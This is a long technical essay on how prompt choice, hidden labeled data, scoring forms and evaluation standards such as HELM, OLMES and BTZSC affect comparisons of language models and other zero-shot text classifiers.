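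The bias can also favor the baseline. *MYOPIA* (2026) compares asking a vision-language model for an image's label directly with taking it through a decision tree. The main results used one direct prompt. A later test of ten paraphrases showed that this prompt was the best complete one for all three models on a dataset of traffic signs. It scored 71%, 37% and 47%, while the paraphrases averaged 60%, 17% and 36%. The direct method therefore scored 11 to 21 points higher than it would have with a typical prompt. The three models rank in the same order under the best prompt and on average, so the choice of prompt mattered much more for comparing the methods than for comparing the models.

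### Labels hidden in the prompt

Choosing a prompt by its accuracy requires labeled examples, which a zero-shot or few-shot setting isn't supposed to have. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) pointed out that many few-shot results depended on such examples without counting them. Brown and colleagues, for instance, tried different phrasings for GPT-3 and kept those that did well on validation data. Perez and colleagues call this "tuned" few-shot learning and argue that, to be judged fairly, it should be compared with a model trained on all the labeled data involved, including the data used to select the prompt.

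Perez and colleagues measured how much the hidden labels helped. They tested nine models, from an 82-million-parameter GPT-2 variant to the largest GPT-3, on completing facts such as a person's birthplace. There were 41 kinds of fact, with about 12 candidate prompts for each, and the models got five solved examples. To choose a prompt using only those five, the researchers used cross-validation. They left out one example, put the other four into the prompt, measured the probability the model assigned to the left-out answer, and repeated this for each example. They also tried a related method based on data compression.

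Both methods chose prompts that scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Smaller models with prompts chosen using held-out labels often beat larger models with prompts chosen without them, so using these labels for only some models could reverse a comparison of model sizes.

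The gap of 5 to 7 points probably overstates how much the labels helped. The best prompt seems to have been chosen and scored on the same test items, about 120 per kind of fact, so its score partly reflects luck.

A true zero-shot user is even worse off, because they have no examples to cross-validate on. They have to write a prompt without feedback, so they can expect a score closer to the average over reasonable prompts than to the best.

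### Does the best prompt stay the best?

Even with labels, the winning prompt depends on the sample. In June 2026, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts on random subsets of GSM8K and MMLU, with five subsets of each size. They used three open models of roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, without solved examples. These are some of the results for subsets of 200 questions:

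| Model and test | Average τ between subsets | Different winners in five subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini, GSM8K | 0.77 | 3 |
| Phi-3 mini, MMLU | 0.68 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.70 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.72 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.46 | 5 |

The rankings agree fairly well overall because the bad prompts score poorly on every subset. The good prompts score too close together to separate with 200 questions, since the standard error at 65% accuracy is 3.4 points. An evaluator can therefore find a decent prompt with a small sample, but which of the good prompts scores highest is mostly due to chance.

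Du and colleagues propose penalizing prompts whose scores vary between subsets. They subtract a multiple of the standard error from each prompt's average score and pick the prompt with the highest result. On subsets not used to choose the prompt, this method beat picking the highest average in 6 of 18 settings, lost in 4 and tied in 8. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between subsets, so the evidence that the penalty helps is weak.

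### Knowing the name and knowing the convention

Labeled data can also reach a prompt through the category definitions it contains. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, has 400,000 pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as "letter" and "memo". Its creators never published definitions of the categories. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (October 2026), Larson and Leach wrote criteria for them and checked every document. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong by these criteria, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters.

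The study used three zero-shot prompts. The first gives only the category names, the second adds dictionary definitions, and the third adds definitions based on the documents themselves. The dictionary version serves as a control because it lengthens the prompt and explains the words without revealing anything about the dataset. If a model does better with dictionary definitions than with names alone, it benefited from a clearer explanation of the categories. If it improves further with the third prompt, it benefited from being told how this benchmark uses the names, which someone learned by studying the documents.

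If one model gets the third kind of definition and another gets only category names, the difference in their scores therefore partly reflects what the evaluators knew. A company with its own annotation rules would want to include them in the prompt, and should test models that way. But if a claim is about what models can do from category names alone, including the definitions gives the model part of the answer.

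Their audit also shows that an uncontrolled setting changed accuracy more than the choice of model did. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so models that need text extract it with character-recognition software, which each research group chooses for itself. Changing this software moved a model's accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, while the reported improvements between successive generations of LayoutLM, a well-known series of document models, were 0.8 and 0.2 points.

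### How much evidence does first place need?

In May 2026, Oh (2026), in *Position*, argued that claims of "state-of-the-art" performance usually rest on a higher average score and nothing else. Readers tend to assume more: that the lead is meaningful, that the model wins on most tasks, and that the lead doesn't depend on a few of them. Oh turned each assumption into a check on the score differences between two models across a benchmark's tasks:

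- The average difference must exceed 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences.
- The leader must win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the order must require removing more than 20% of the tasks, even when the critic chooses which ones to remove.

Oh applied the checks to the top 20 models, or all models if there were fewer, on each of ten public leaderboards for text, images, sound and other data. The leader failed at least one check in more than half of the comparisons. On HELM's version of MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where claims of being the best are most likely. Using more of MMLU's 57 subjects didn't reduce the failures.

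The checks overlap more than Oh suggests. If the differences follow a bell curve, all three checks depend only on the ratio of the average difference to the standard deviation. Winning 60% of tasks requires a ratio of 0.25, and staying ahead after the most favorable 20% are removed requires 0.35, so the third check is the strictest. The ratio also measures consistency rather than size, so a model that leads by 0.1 points on every task passes all three checks, although few users would notice the difference.

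Oh took the leaderboards' scores as given and didn't vary the prompts, so the leads that failed the checks were doubtful even apart from any effect of the protocol. A lead that passes every check could still disappear under another template.

### When the labels feed a study

Outside leaderboards, changing the prompt can change the conclusion of a study that uses model-written labels as data. For example, a political scientist might have a model mark which sentences in party manifestos take a right-wing economic position, then test whether one party's manifestos contain more of them than another's.

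Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts from each of two groups, and 30% of the texts in each group belong to the class of interest. With one prompt, the model marks 30% of both groups, and the researcher correctly finds no difference. With a second prompt, it wrongly marks some extra texts on a topic that only the second group discusses, so the rates become 30% and 35%. A standard test then gives *p* = 0.017, which most journals would accept as a significant difference, even though the second prompt's accuracy could be only 2.5 points lower than the first's.

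Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They call it "LLM hacking" after *p*-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result, but the term also covers honest mistakes. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this class is more common in one group than in the other" for 37 labeling tasks from 21 datasets. Then they had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, most of them zero-shot, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

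The risk of a wrong conclusion was the average of two error rates. The first is how often the model's labels showed a difference where the human labels showed none. The second is how often the model's labels missed or reversed a difference that the human labels showed. The risk was 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest. A researcher who always concluded "no difference" without reading any labels would also have a risk of 50%, because the first rate would be 0% and the second 100%.

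Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if the human labels give *p* = 0.04 and the model's labels give *p* = 0.06, though the two results hardly differ. Error rates approached 70% for hypotheses close to the 0.05 threshold and were lower for larger effects.

It was easy to get a false result by deliberately choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, some combination produced a significant result in the wrong direction. Repeated testing partly explains the 94%. The 18 models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one false positive would appear 99% of the time. The reversals are harder to explain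 by chance, because each has to be significant in the opposite direction from a real effect.

The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, while the task accounted for 21% and the model's labeling performance for 8%. This is compatible with hacking being easy, because prompts with similar overall error rates can still go wrong on different hypotheses, just as two equally accurate prompts can mislabel different reviews. Looking for a generally better prompt therefore does little to reduce an honest researcher's risk, but a dishonest researcher can still pick whichever prompt gives the desired result.

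Human labels protected better against false positives. With only 100 human labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. But such a small sample misses many real differences, and even 1,000 human labels left the overall risk of error at about 20%. Statistical corrections for the model's errors brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues recommend committing to a model and prompt before seeing the results, and reporting every combination tried.

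## What does a fixed evaluation standard settle?

Running every model under the same documented protocol is one way to keep these choices from deciding a comparison. This cancels out the prompt's general effect on scores, but the prompt can still suit some models better than others. Existing standards differ in how much of the protocol they leave to the user.

### HELM and EleutherAI's harness

Stanford's HELM holds nearly all test conditions constant. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that developers had tested their models on such different data that many couldn't be compared. The average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tasks. Liang and colleagues raised this to 96.0% by running 30 models from 12 organizations with the same prompts, each containing five solved examples. The runs took about 17 million queries, $38,001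 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of GPU time. They kept the prompts simple to encourage models that respond well to plain requests.

Liang and colleagues also found that no prompt suited every model. In the cloze form of a multiple-choice test, the evaluator scores each option's text without listing the options in the prompt. This can give very different results from the multiple-choice form. Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% on HellaSwag in the cloze form with no examples, but 30.2% in the multiple-choice form with five examples. The better form differed between models, which the researchers regard as a basic obstacle to fair standardization.

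Identical conditions don't guarantee a meaningful score either. In one HELM task, models classify whether a study belongs in a systematic review. Several models scored exactly 97.5%, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 40.8%. The first group's scores are identical possibly because those models gave the more common answer every time.

EleutherAI's harness lets users choose the benchmarks but supplies a default protocol for each one. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* explains how its developers choose these defaults. If the people who train language models agree on a procedure, the developers use it. Otherwise, they look for a clear official implementation, then for agreement among evaluators, and finally choose their favorite among the common versions. Trainers come first partly because they are hard to persuade and because many don't release their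 models, so others have to copy their methods to get comparable scores. The defaults therefore follow common practice, which isn't always best.

Users can change a prompt by editing one line of a configuration file, so a reader needs the configuration as well as the harness's version. The harness calculates a standard error by default, and it can save every output for later checking.

*Lessons from the Trenches* also compares the two forms on ARC-Challenge without any solved examples (accuracy in percent):

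| Model | Cloze | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

The ranking barely depends on the form here. Only GPT-NeoX and Falcon change places, and both score close to chance in the multiple-choice form. But Mistral's lead over Falcon grows from 10 points to 47.

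### The OLMES rules

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) created OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, because earlier efforts fixed their settings without always explaining them, and most developers didn't adopt them. It covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and its designers tested their choices on 15 open base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. *OLMES* begins with the scores that different sources had published for ARC-Challenge. Some of them, with the standard's own scores in the last row, were:

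| Source | Solved examples | Form | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | cloze | 59.4 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | cloze | 49.4 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | unclear, probably cloze | 48.8 | – | 55.5 |
| Falcon paper | 0 | cloze | 49.4 | – | 54.9 |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | multiple choice | 67.6 | 78.6 | – |
| *OLMES* | 5 | higher of the two | 67.3 | 79.3 | 78.6 |

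Llama 2 13B's scores range from 48.8% to 67.6%. The leaderboard and the Llama 3 model card both used 25 examples, but Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by less than 1 point on the leaderboard and by 11 points on the model card.

Under OLMES, evaluators use the test split if its labels are public and the validation split otherwise. If a dataset has more than 1,500 items, they run a sample of 1,000, drawn with a fixed random seed so that everyone gets the same items. The exception is MMLU, which they run in full. The designers argue that extra items would add little, because prompt format causes more variation than sampling does. This argument is weaker when comparing two OLMES scores, because the format is then fixed and sampling error is a large part of the remaining noise.

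**Formatting.** Most prompts put "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it, with no further instructions. MMLU keeps its original instruction line, and a few tasks use other wording, such as "Goal:" for PIQA. In the multiple-choice form, the options are labeled A, B, C and so on, with a space before each letter. Many tokenizers encode "A" differently when a space precedes it, so the added space makes the letter in the list the same token as the letter in the answer.

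The designers hand-picked five fixed examples for each benchmark from its training data. They skipped ambiguous questions and balanced the correct answers across the letters, since a model might favor A if A were correct in four of the five examples.

**Normalization.** In the cloze form, three benchmarks use the ratio that corrects for an option's probability without the question, five divide by the option's length in characters, and two use the plain sum. The designers chose among these partly on principle and partly by seeing which worked best. On ARC-Challenge, the ratio gave the highest score for 10 of the 15 models. Dividing by characters worked at least as well for the other five, but four of those models score higher in the multiple-choice form, so the choice doesn't affect their reported scores.

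OLMES gives each of MMLU's 57 subjects equal weight in the average. *Lessons from the Trenches* says the average over all questions is correct, because MMLU's official script computes it. Two careful standards therefore define the same score differently, although the two averages differed by at most 1.6 points in the OLMES tests.

### ARC-Challenge step by step

ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, few enough to run them all. Every prompt starts with the same five solved questions and ends with the question to be answered. The first solved question asks which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands together, and its answer is "dry palms". In a sample prompt in *OLMES*, the final question describes a river current flowing north, wind blowing on a boat's sails, and the boat traveling northeast. The model has to name the direction in which the wind pushes.

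For the cloze run, the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the software calculates the log-probability of each option's text, such as "east". It then subtracts the log-probability of the same text after "Answer:" alone, and picks the option with the highest result. For the multiple-choice run, the options appear under every question, including the solved ones, and the software picks the most probable letter. The evaluator calculates the accuracy of both runs and reports the higher one:

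| Model | Cloze | Multiple choice | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 31.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| StableLM2 1.6B | 47.3 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 49.7 | 27.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.2 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |

Eight of the 15 models, including Pythia and Falcon, score 24% to 28% in the multiple-choice form, which is close to guessing. Their cloze scores of 31% to 50% show that they can identify some of the correct answers but can't yet match an answer to its letter. This skill doesn't depend only on size, since StableLM2 has it at 1.6 billion parameters and Falcon lacks it at 7 billion.

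Models learn to handle the multiple-choice form during training. The designers tested one version of Ai2's OLMo 7B on MMLU at different points in its training. Its multiple-choice score stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens, then rose above the cloze score, which leveled off. Before that point, developers could use only the cloze score to check whether the model was learning anything that MMLU tests. GPT-NeoX 20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze form but 26.5% in the multiple-choice form. *Lessons from the Trenches* suggests that if the multiple-choice form had been standard at the time, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless.

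The cloze form hides differences between strong models. Llama 3 8B beats Llama 2 13B by 12 points in the multiple-choice form but by less than 1 point in the cloze form. The cloze form also leaves the alternatives out of the prompt, so a model has no sensible way to score an option such as "none of the above". HellaSwag and WinoGrande (a test of resolving ambiguous references) are exceptions. Their correct answers are natural continuations of a text, which base models learn to produce, and even Llama 3 70B did slightly better on them in the cloze form.

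OLMES puts five solved examples in every prompt, so none of its scores are zero-shot. It shows how to standardize an evaluation, but a zero-shot version would have to convey the task and answer format another way, probably through the instructions that OLMES mostly leaves out. The zero-shot figures for Mistral and Falcon above suggest that it would also need both forms, at least for base models.

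### From one leaderboard to shared records

The Open LLM Leaderboard applied a fixed protocol on a much larger scale. Hugging Face built it after trying to reproduce published results and finding this nearly impossible, according to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Fourrier, who worked on the leaderboard, says its team evaluated about 11,000 open models in two years. In a post on March 14, 2025, burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard had been retired and listed community leaderboards to use instead.

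Ai2 extended its own standard in June 2026 with *olmo-eval*, a software workbench for developers who test a model repeatedly while building it. It separates the task (the data, prompts and scoring) from the harness that runs the model, so a developer can give the model a search tool without redefining the benchmark. One task can have named variants, such as one with no examples in the prompt and one with three. The software stores the settings and results of every run in the same format.

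The workbench also reports a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that an evaluator can reliably distinguish from noise, and compares two versions of a model question by question, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two versions have accuracies of about 85% on 1,000 questions. Under a common convention (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 4.5 points. If the versions differ in correctness on only 10% of the questions, a question-by-question comparison has a standard error of about √(0.10/1000), or 1 point, which lowers the minimum detectable effect to about 2.8 points.

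Other projects try to document the differences between protocols instead of replacing them with a single protocol. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a shared format for recording results, because evaluation programs produce different scores for nominally the same test and record their settings inconsistently. Its collection held about 230,000 results when IBM Research described it in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. A related tool, *Evaluation Cards*, combines such records with information about the models and benchmarks to show how complete the documentation is and whether scores are comparable. Readers can use a complete record to see that two scores come from different prompts, but finding out what the scores would have been with the same prompt requires a new run.

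### Objections to a single standard

A fixed prompt may suit one model better than another. OLMES argues that a standard shouldn't adapt to a model's peculiarities, such as being able to handle only one style of option label, and that it should encourage models that can cope with any reasonable prompt. It's fair to expect this of models, but a low score could still come from a poor match with the prompt rather than from missing knowledge.

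To see how much small changes matter, they altered the punctuation and the word before the answer, replaced three of the five examples, or did both. They ran five models on three benchmarks. The average over all four versions never differed from the standard score by more than 1.4 points. This slightly understates the effect because the average includes the standard version, and the largest single change was 2.8 points. Only one pair of models changed order. On ARC-Easy, Gemma 2 2B led Llama 2 7B by 0.3 points under the standard and trailed by 1.6 points with both changes. A single clear prompt with examples therefore seems good enough to distinguish models that are far apart, but not models within a point or two of each other.

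Reporting the higher of a model's multiple-choice and cloze scores gives every model two chances. If both forms had the same true accuracy, with independent sampling errors of 1.4 points, taking the higher score would add about 0.8 points on average. This is small, but two models' scores can also come from different forms of the test. Under OLMES, Llama 2 13B leads Falcon 7B by 17.6 points on ARC-Challenge, with Llama's score from the multiple-choice form and Falcon's from the cloze form. When both are scored on the cloze form, the lead is 6.5 points. The larger gap includes Llama's ability to use a list of options, which matters to someone building a quiz program but much less to someone comparing only scientific knowledge. *OLMES* publishes both scores for its 15 main models so readers can choose, and others who follow the standard should also publish both.

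A public format also gives developers something to train for. According to *Lessons from the Trenches*, some developers fine-tuned their models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the separators in particular versions of the harness. This can raise a score without improving the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Evaluators can check for this by making small changes like those in the OLMES test, since a model trained on exact separators should lose more points than other models when the separators change. But this check wouldn't catch a model that has learned the test questions themselves. Detecting that requires questions the developer has never seen.

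Developers can ignore the standard, and this is the hardest objection to answer. HELM had offered a common setup since 2022, but developers kept using their own, and Liquid AI was still building a private harness in 2025. The OLMES designers hope that open code and stated reasons for their choices will persuade more groups to join. These remove some excuses, but a developer whose model does badly under the standard still has a reason to report results from a different setup.

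### What to report without a standard

Even if every developer used the same protocol, that would not establish what the benchmark measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran every model in the same setup. A statistical method that psychologists use to infer abilities from test scores mostly recovered the models' sizes rather than distinct abilities.

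For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. About a fifth required a structured output format such as JSON, which can itself be difficult to produce. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

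Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for people who create benchmarks:

- define what the benchmark measures
- keep other skills, such as following a format, from affecting the score
- choose representative items
- explain the limits of any reused data
- check whether models saw the items in training
- use statistics to compare models
- analyze the errors
- justify the link between the test and the claim

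Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K as an example. The benchmark's creators gave their own model a calculator, so another group's score could differ just because its model had none. Bean and colleagues recommend making the calculator part of the benchmark, or letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates.

An evaluator who reports a single score can use most of the same list. *Lessons from the Trenches* adds the technical details: the code, the exact prompts, the decoding settings, the rules for extracting answers, and how much work went into the prompt and on which data. This is what a record could look like for an invented zero-shot score of 88.2%:

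| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the model gives English product reviews the same label as the store's staff |
| Model | Instruction-tuned, 8 billion parameters, exact revision, run on December 1, 2026 |
| Data | New random sample of 1,000 store reviews, 600 positive and 400 negative |
| Prompt | "Is this product review positive or negative? Answer with one word.", a line break, then the review; chat markers on |
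| Solved examples | None |
| Choice of prompt | Best of three on 50 other labeled reviews (90%, against 86% and 84%) |
| Decoding | Greedy, at most 20 tokens, 16-bit numbers, one run |
| Reading the answer | Exact match with "positive" or "negative", ignoring capitals and punctuation |
| Unreadable answers | 30, all counted as wrong |
| Check of the reader | One person read 100 answers and agreed with the program on 99 |
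| Result | Accuracy 88.2% (882 of 1,000), macro F1 0.89 |
| Uncertainty | Standard error 1.0 point, 95% interval 86.2% to 90.2% |
| Possible exposure | The reviews were public before the model's training ended; no test for memorization |
| Errors | Of 50 wrong labels read by hand, 21 were on reviews that mix praise and complaints |
| Files | Code with software versions, the 1,000 items and every raw output |

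The record shows that the 88.2% score isn't strictly zero-shot, because 50 labeled reviews were used to choose the prompt, even though the prompt itself contained no examples. A perfect parser could raise the score to at most 91.2%, which would require all 30 unreadable answers to be correct. The 95% interval accounts only for the random sampling of reviews, so another prompt could move the score outside it.

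If a second model scores 90.0% on the same reviews, the two totals alone don't show whether it is better. The saved outputs let the reader count how many reviews each model got right that the other got wrong. With counts of 30 for the second model and 12 for the first, the 1.8-point lead is unlikely to be chance (*p* is about 0.01). With counts of 90 and 72, the lead is the same size, but chance could easily explain it (*p* is about 0.2).

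## How can language models be compared fairly with other zero-shot classifiers?

OLMES and HELM compare language models with one another. Three other kinds of model, often much smaller, can also classify texts without labeled examples. An evaluator can give all four kinds the same texts and labels. The prompt is harder to hold constant, because most of the other models don't take one.

### Four ways to assign a label

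Suppose a bank wants to sort the message "My new card still hasn't come", and two of its labels are "card arrival" and "lost card".

**Entailment models** judge each label in turn, as in the method of Yin and colleagues. For a sentence such as "This message is about card arrival", they compute three logits, for whether the message implies the sentence (*e*), is neutral toward it (*n*) or contradicts it (*c*). One way to combine them is the log-odds of entailment:

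*s* = *e* − log(exp(*n*) + exp(*c*)).

The software picks the label with the highest score.

**Embedding models** pick the label whose vector, *l*, is closest to the message's vector, *t*, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*t*, *l*) = *t* · *l* / (‖*t*‖ ‖*l*‖).

**Rerankers** come from search engines, where they sort documents by relevance to a query. For classification, the message serves as the query and the labels serve as the documents. Some recent rerankers are language models with extra training. Qwen3-Reranker, for example, gets a prompt asking whether a document fits a query, and its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

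*p* = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no))).

**Large language models** (LLMs) can take all the labels at once in the prompt, and the evaluator identifies the chosen label from the model's probabilities or its written answer.

The four methods need very different amounts of computation. With 10,000 messages and 77 labels, an embedding model runs 10,077 times, because it embeds each message and each label once. An entailment model or reranker runs once for every message-label pair, or 770,000 times. An LLM given all the labels in one prompt runs 10,000 times, though each input is longer and the model is usually larger.

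### Why earlier benchmarks couldn't compare them

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, is the best-known benchmark for embedding models. Aarab points out that its classification tasks aren't zero-shot. The model turns labeled texts into vectors, and MTEB then trains a linear probe on them without using the names of the labels.

A probe can succeed where matching by label name fails. Suppose two-dimensional vectors put positive reviews at an angle of 40° and negative reviews at 20°, with the label "positive" at 60° and "negative" at 50°. A probe can put a boundary at 30° and classify every review correctly. Cosine similarity picks the closer label, which is "negative" for every review, so it misclassifies all the positive ones. In Aarab's zero-shot tests, the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had an accuracy of 0.49 and a macro F1 of 0.35 on Amazon reviews. On a balanced set, giving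 every review the same label would produce almost the same figures (0.50 and 0.33).

Other benchmarks were zero-shot but narrow. According to Aarab's survey of them, Yin and colleagues tested only entailment models and used three datasets. A 2020 benchmark also used three datasets, a 2023 benchmark covered only topic classification, and a 2024 study of small language models left out embedding models and rerankers.

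### The BTZSC protocol

BTZSC, from March 2026, tests all four kinds of model on 22 English datasets. Eleven cover topic, six sentiment, three intent and two emotion, and the number of classes ranges from 2 to 77. The 38 models include three plain encoders as a baseline. Plain encoders, such as BERT, have learned general language patterns but have not been trained to match texts to labels.

Aarab used no labeled examples from these datasets to train or select a model. The benchmark also leaves out models whose developers list the datasets as training material. Undocumented overlap is still possible, because all the datasets are public.

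Aarab used one sentence template for each dataset's labels, gave every model the same sentences, and didn't tune them for any model or dataset. The templates and class names come from a 2023 project that trained entailment models, so their wording may suit entailment models best.

The rest of the input differs between families. Embedding models get the instructions and prefixes their developers recommend. Qwen3-Reranker gets a prompt in its own format, including chat markers. The LLMs all get the same prompt, which Aarab prints without chat markers. The prompt contains an instruction to answer with exactly one letter, the text, and the lettered options, and it ends with "Answer: The correct option is letter". The software picks the option whose letter has the highest next-token probability.

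BTZSC computes macro F1 on each dataset and averages the 22 results with equal weight. The best model of each kind scored:

| Kind (number tested) | Best model | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerankers (6) | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| LLMs (7) | Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding models (11) | gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
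| Entailment models (11) | DeBERTa-v3-large, three-way | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Plain encoders (3) | BERT-large | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Size explains some of these differences. The best embedding model has 434 million parameters and the best entailment model has 304 million, while the best reranker has 8 billion. The reranker's 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 0.61, about the same as the best embedding and entailment models. Larger embedding models gained little, with Qwen3-Embedding scoring 0.58 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.59 at 8 billion. Aarab recommends embedding models when speed matters.

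None of the LLMs has more than about 12 billion parameters, because Aarab was interested in models fast enough for large-scale use. The results therefore don't show how the leading commercial LLMs would compare with a good reranker.

### How the metric and the average affect the ranking

In one of the datasets, the task is to decide whether a statement about a social group is sexist. BERT-large has an accuracy of 0.91 on this task, close to Mistral-Nemo's 0.95, but its macro F1 score is 0.48, compared with 0.81 for Mistral-Nemo. Only about 8% of the statements belong to the smaller class, so BERT-large does no better than a program that always chooses the larger one, which would have an accuracy of about 0.92 and a macro F1 score of about 0.48.

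Macro F1 can also favor a model that nearly always picks the common class. On this dataset, BERT-large seems to do that, while the entailment model bart-large-mnli seems to pick the rare class almost every time, with an accuracy of 0.08 and a macro F1 of 0.07. Neither model can do the task, yet BERT-large's macro F1 is 0.41 higher. BERT-large's average macro F1 across the 22 datasets is 0.30, against 0.51 for bart-large-mnli, and this one dataset narrows that gap by almost 0.02. Macro recall, the average of the classes' recalls, is similar for both models, at 0.49 for BERT-large and 0.51 for bart-large-mnli, and guessing gives 0.50. Aarab reports macro recall in an appendix.

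Weighting every dataset equally also affects the ranking. Eleven of the 22 datasets count as topic classification, but seven of those are yes-or-no checks for things like insults, threats or factual errors. LLMs do well on the four of these seven that use comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. If the four task types counted equally instead, the reranker would still lead with 0.69, but two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct, would score about 0.61 and pass Mistral-Nemo, at about 0.59.

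Aarab also ran the models zero-shot on eight English classification tasks from MTEB to check that the results didn't depend on the choice of datasets. The BTZSC and MTEB rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.69, so roughly 15% of model pairs changed order. This overstates the agreement because three of the eight tasks are also in BTZSC, with identical scores in both, and because the comparison includes some very weak models that come last on any set of tasks. Among the embedding models alone, τ was only 0.31.

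Qwen3-Reranker-8B also came first on the MTEB tasks, with 0.71. The best embedding models scored 0.67 and the best LLMs 0.62, reversing their earlier order. The evidence that the reranker leads is therefore much stronger than the evidence that LLMs beat embedding models.

### Does the shared prompt hold the LLMs back?

BTZSC doesn't vary its prompts or label sentences, and Aarab leaves improving them to future work. The results on individual datasets give some reason to think that the LLM prompt lowered some models' scores a lot.

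The BANKING77 dataset sorts bank customers' requests into 77 intents, so the prompt needs 77 different single-character options. The English alphabet has only 52 letters, counting capitals and lower case separately. At least 25 options must therefore be digits, symbols or foreign letters, although the prompt asks for a letter. Alzahrani and colleagues found that unusual option symbols can change how models rank, even on four-option questions.

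Four BTZSC datasets have more than 30 classes. Averaging macro F1 separately for these and for the other 18 gives:

| Model | Four datasets with 32 to 77 classes | Other 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B (LLM) | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Nemo (LLM) | 0.30 | 0.75 |

About three quarters of the reranker's overall lead over Qwen3-8B comes from the four datasets with many classes. On the other datasets, the two models are less than 2 points apart.

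The reranker and the embedding model judge each label separately and never use letters, which may explain their advantage. But developers also train both kinds of model specifically to match related texts, and that could help just as much in telling 77 similar intents apart. An evaluator could separate these explanations with a test that BTZSC doesn't include, which is to give Qwen3-8B one label at a time and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as is done for the reranker.

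The second sign is that Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was close to guessing on all 13 datasets with two classes, with a macro recall between 0.47 and 0.57. On one of them, Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short excerpts from film reviews, it had a macro F1 of 0.49 and an accuracy of 0.51. This is strange because the model can clearly use a long list of lettered options. It scored 0.39 on BANKING77, where guessing would give about 0.01.

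Pecher and colleagues got much better results from the same model on SST-2, whose sentences come from the same collection of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Across ten instructive prompts with written answers, the model averaged 71.1% accuracy without chat markers and 87.3% with them. The standard deviation across prompts was 3.7 points with the markers and 19.5 points without them, so a score near 51% without them would be only about one standard deviation below average.

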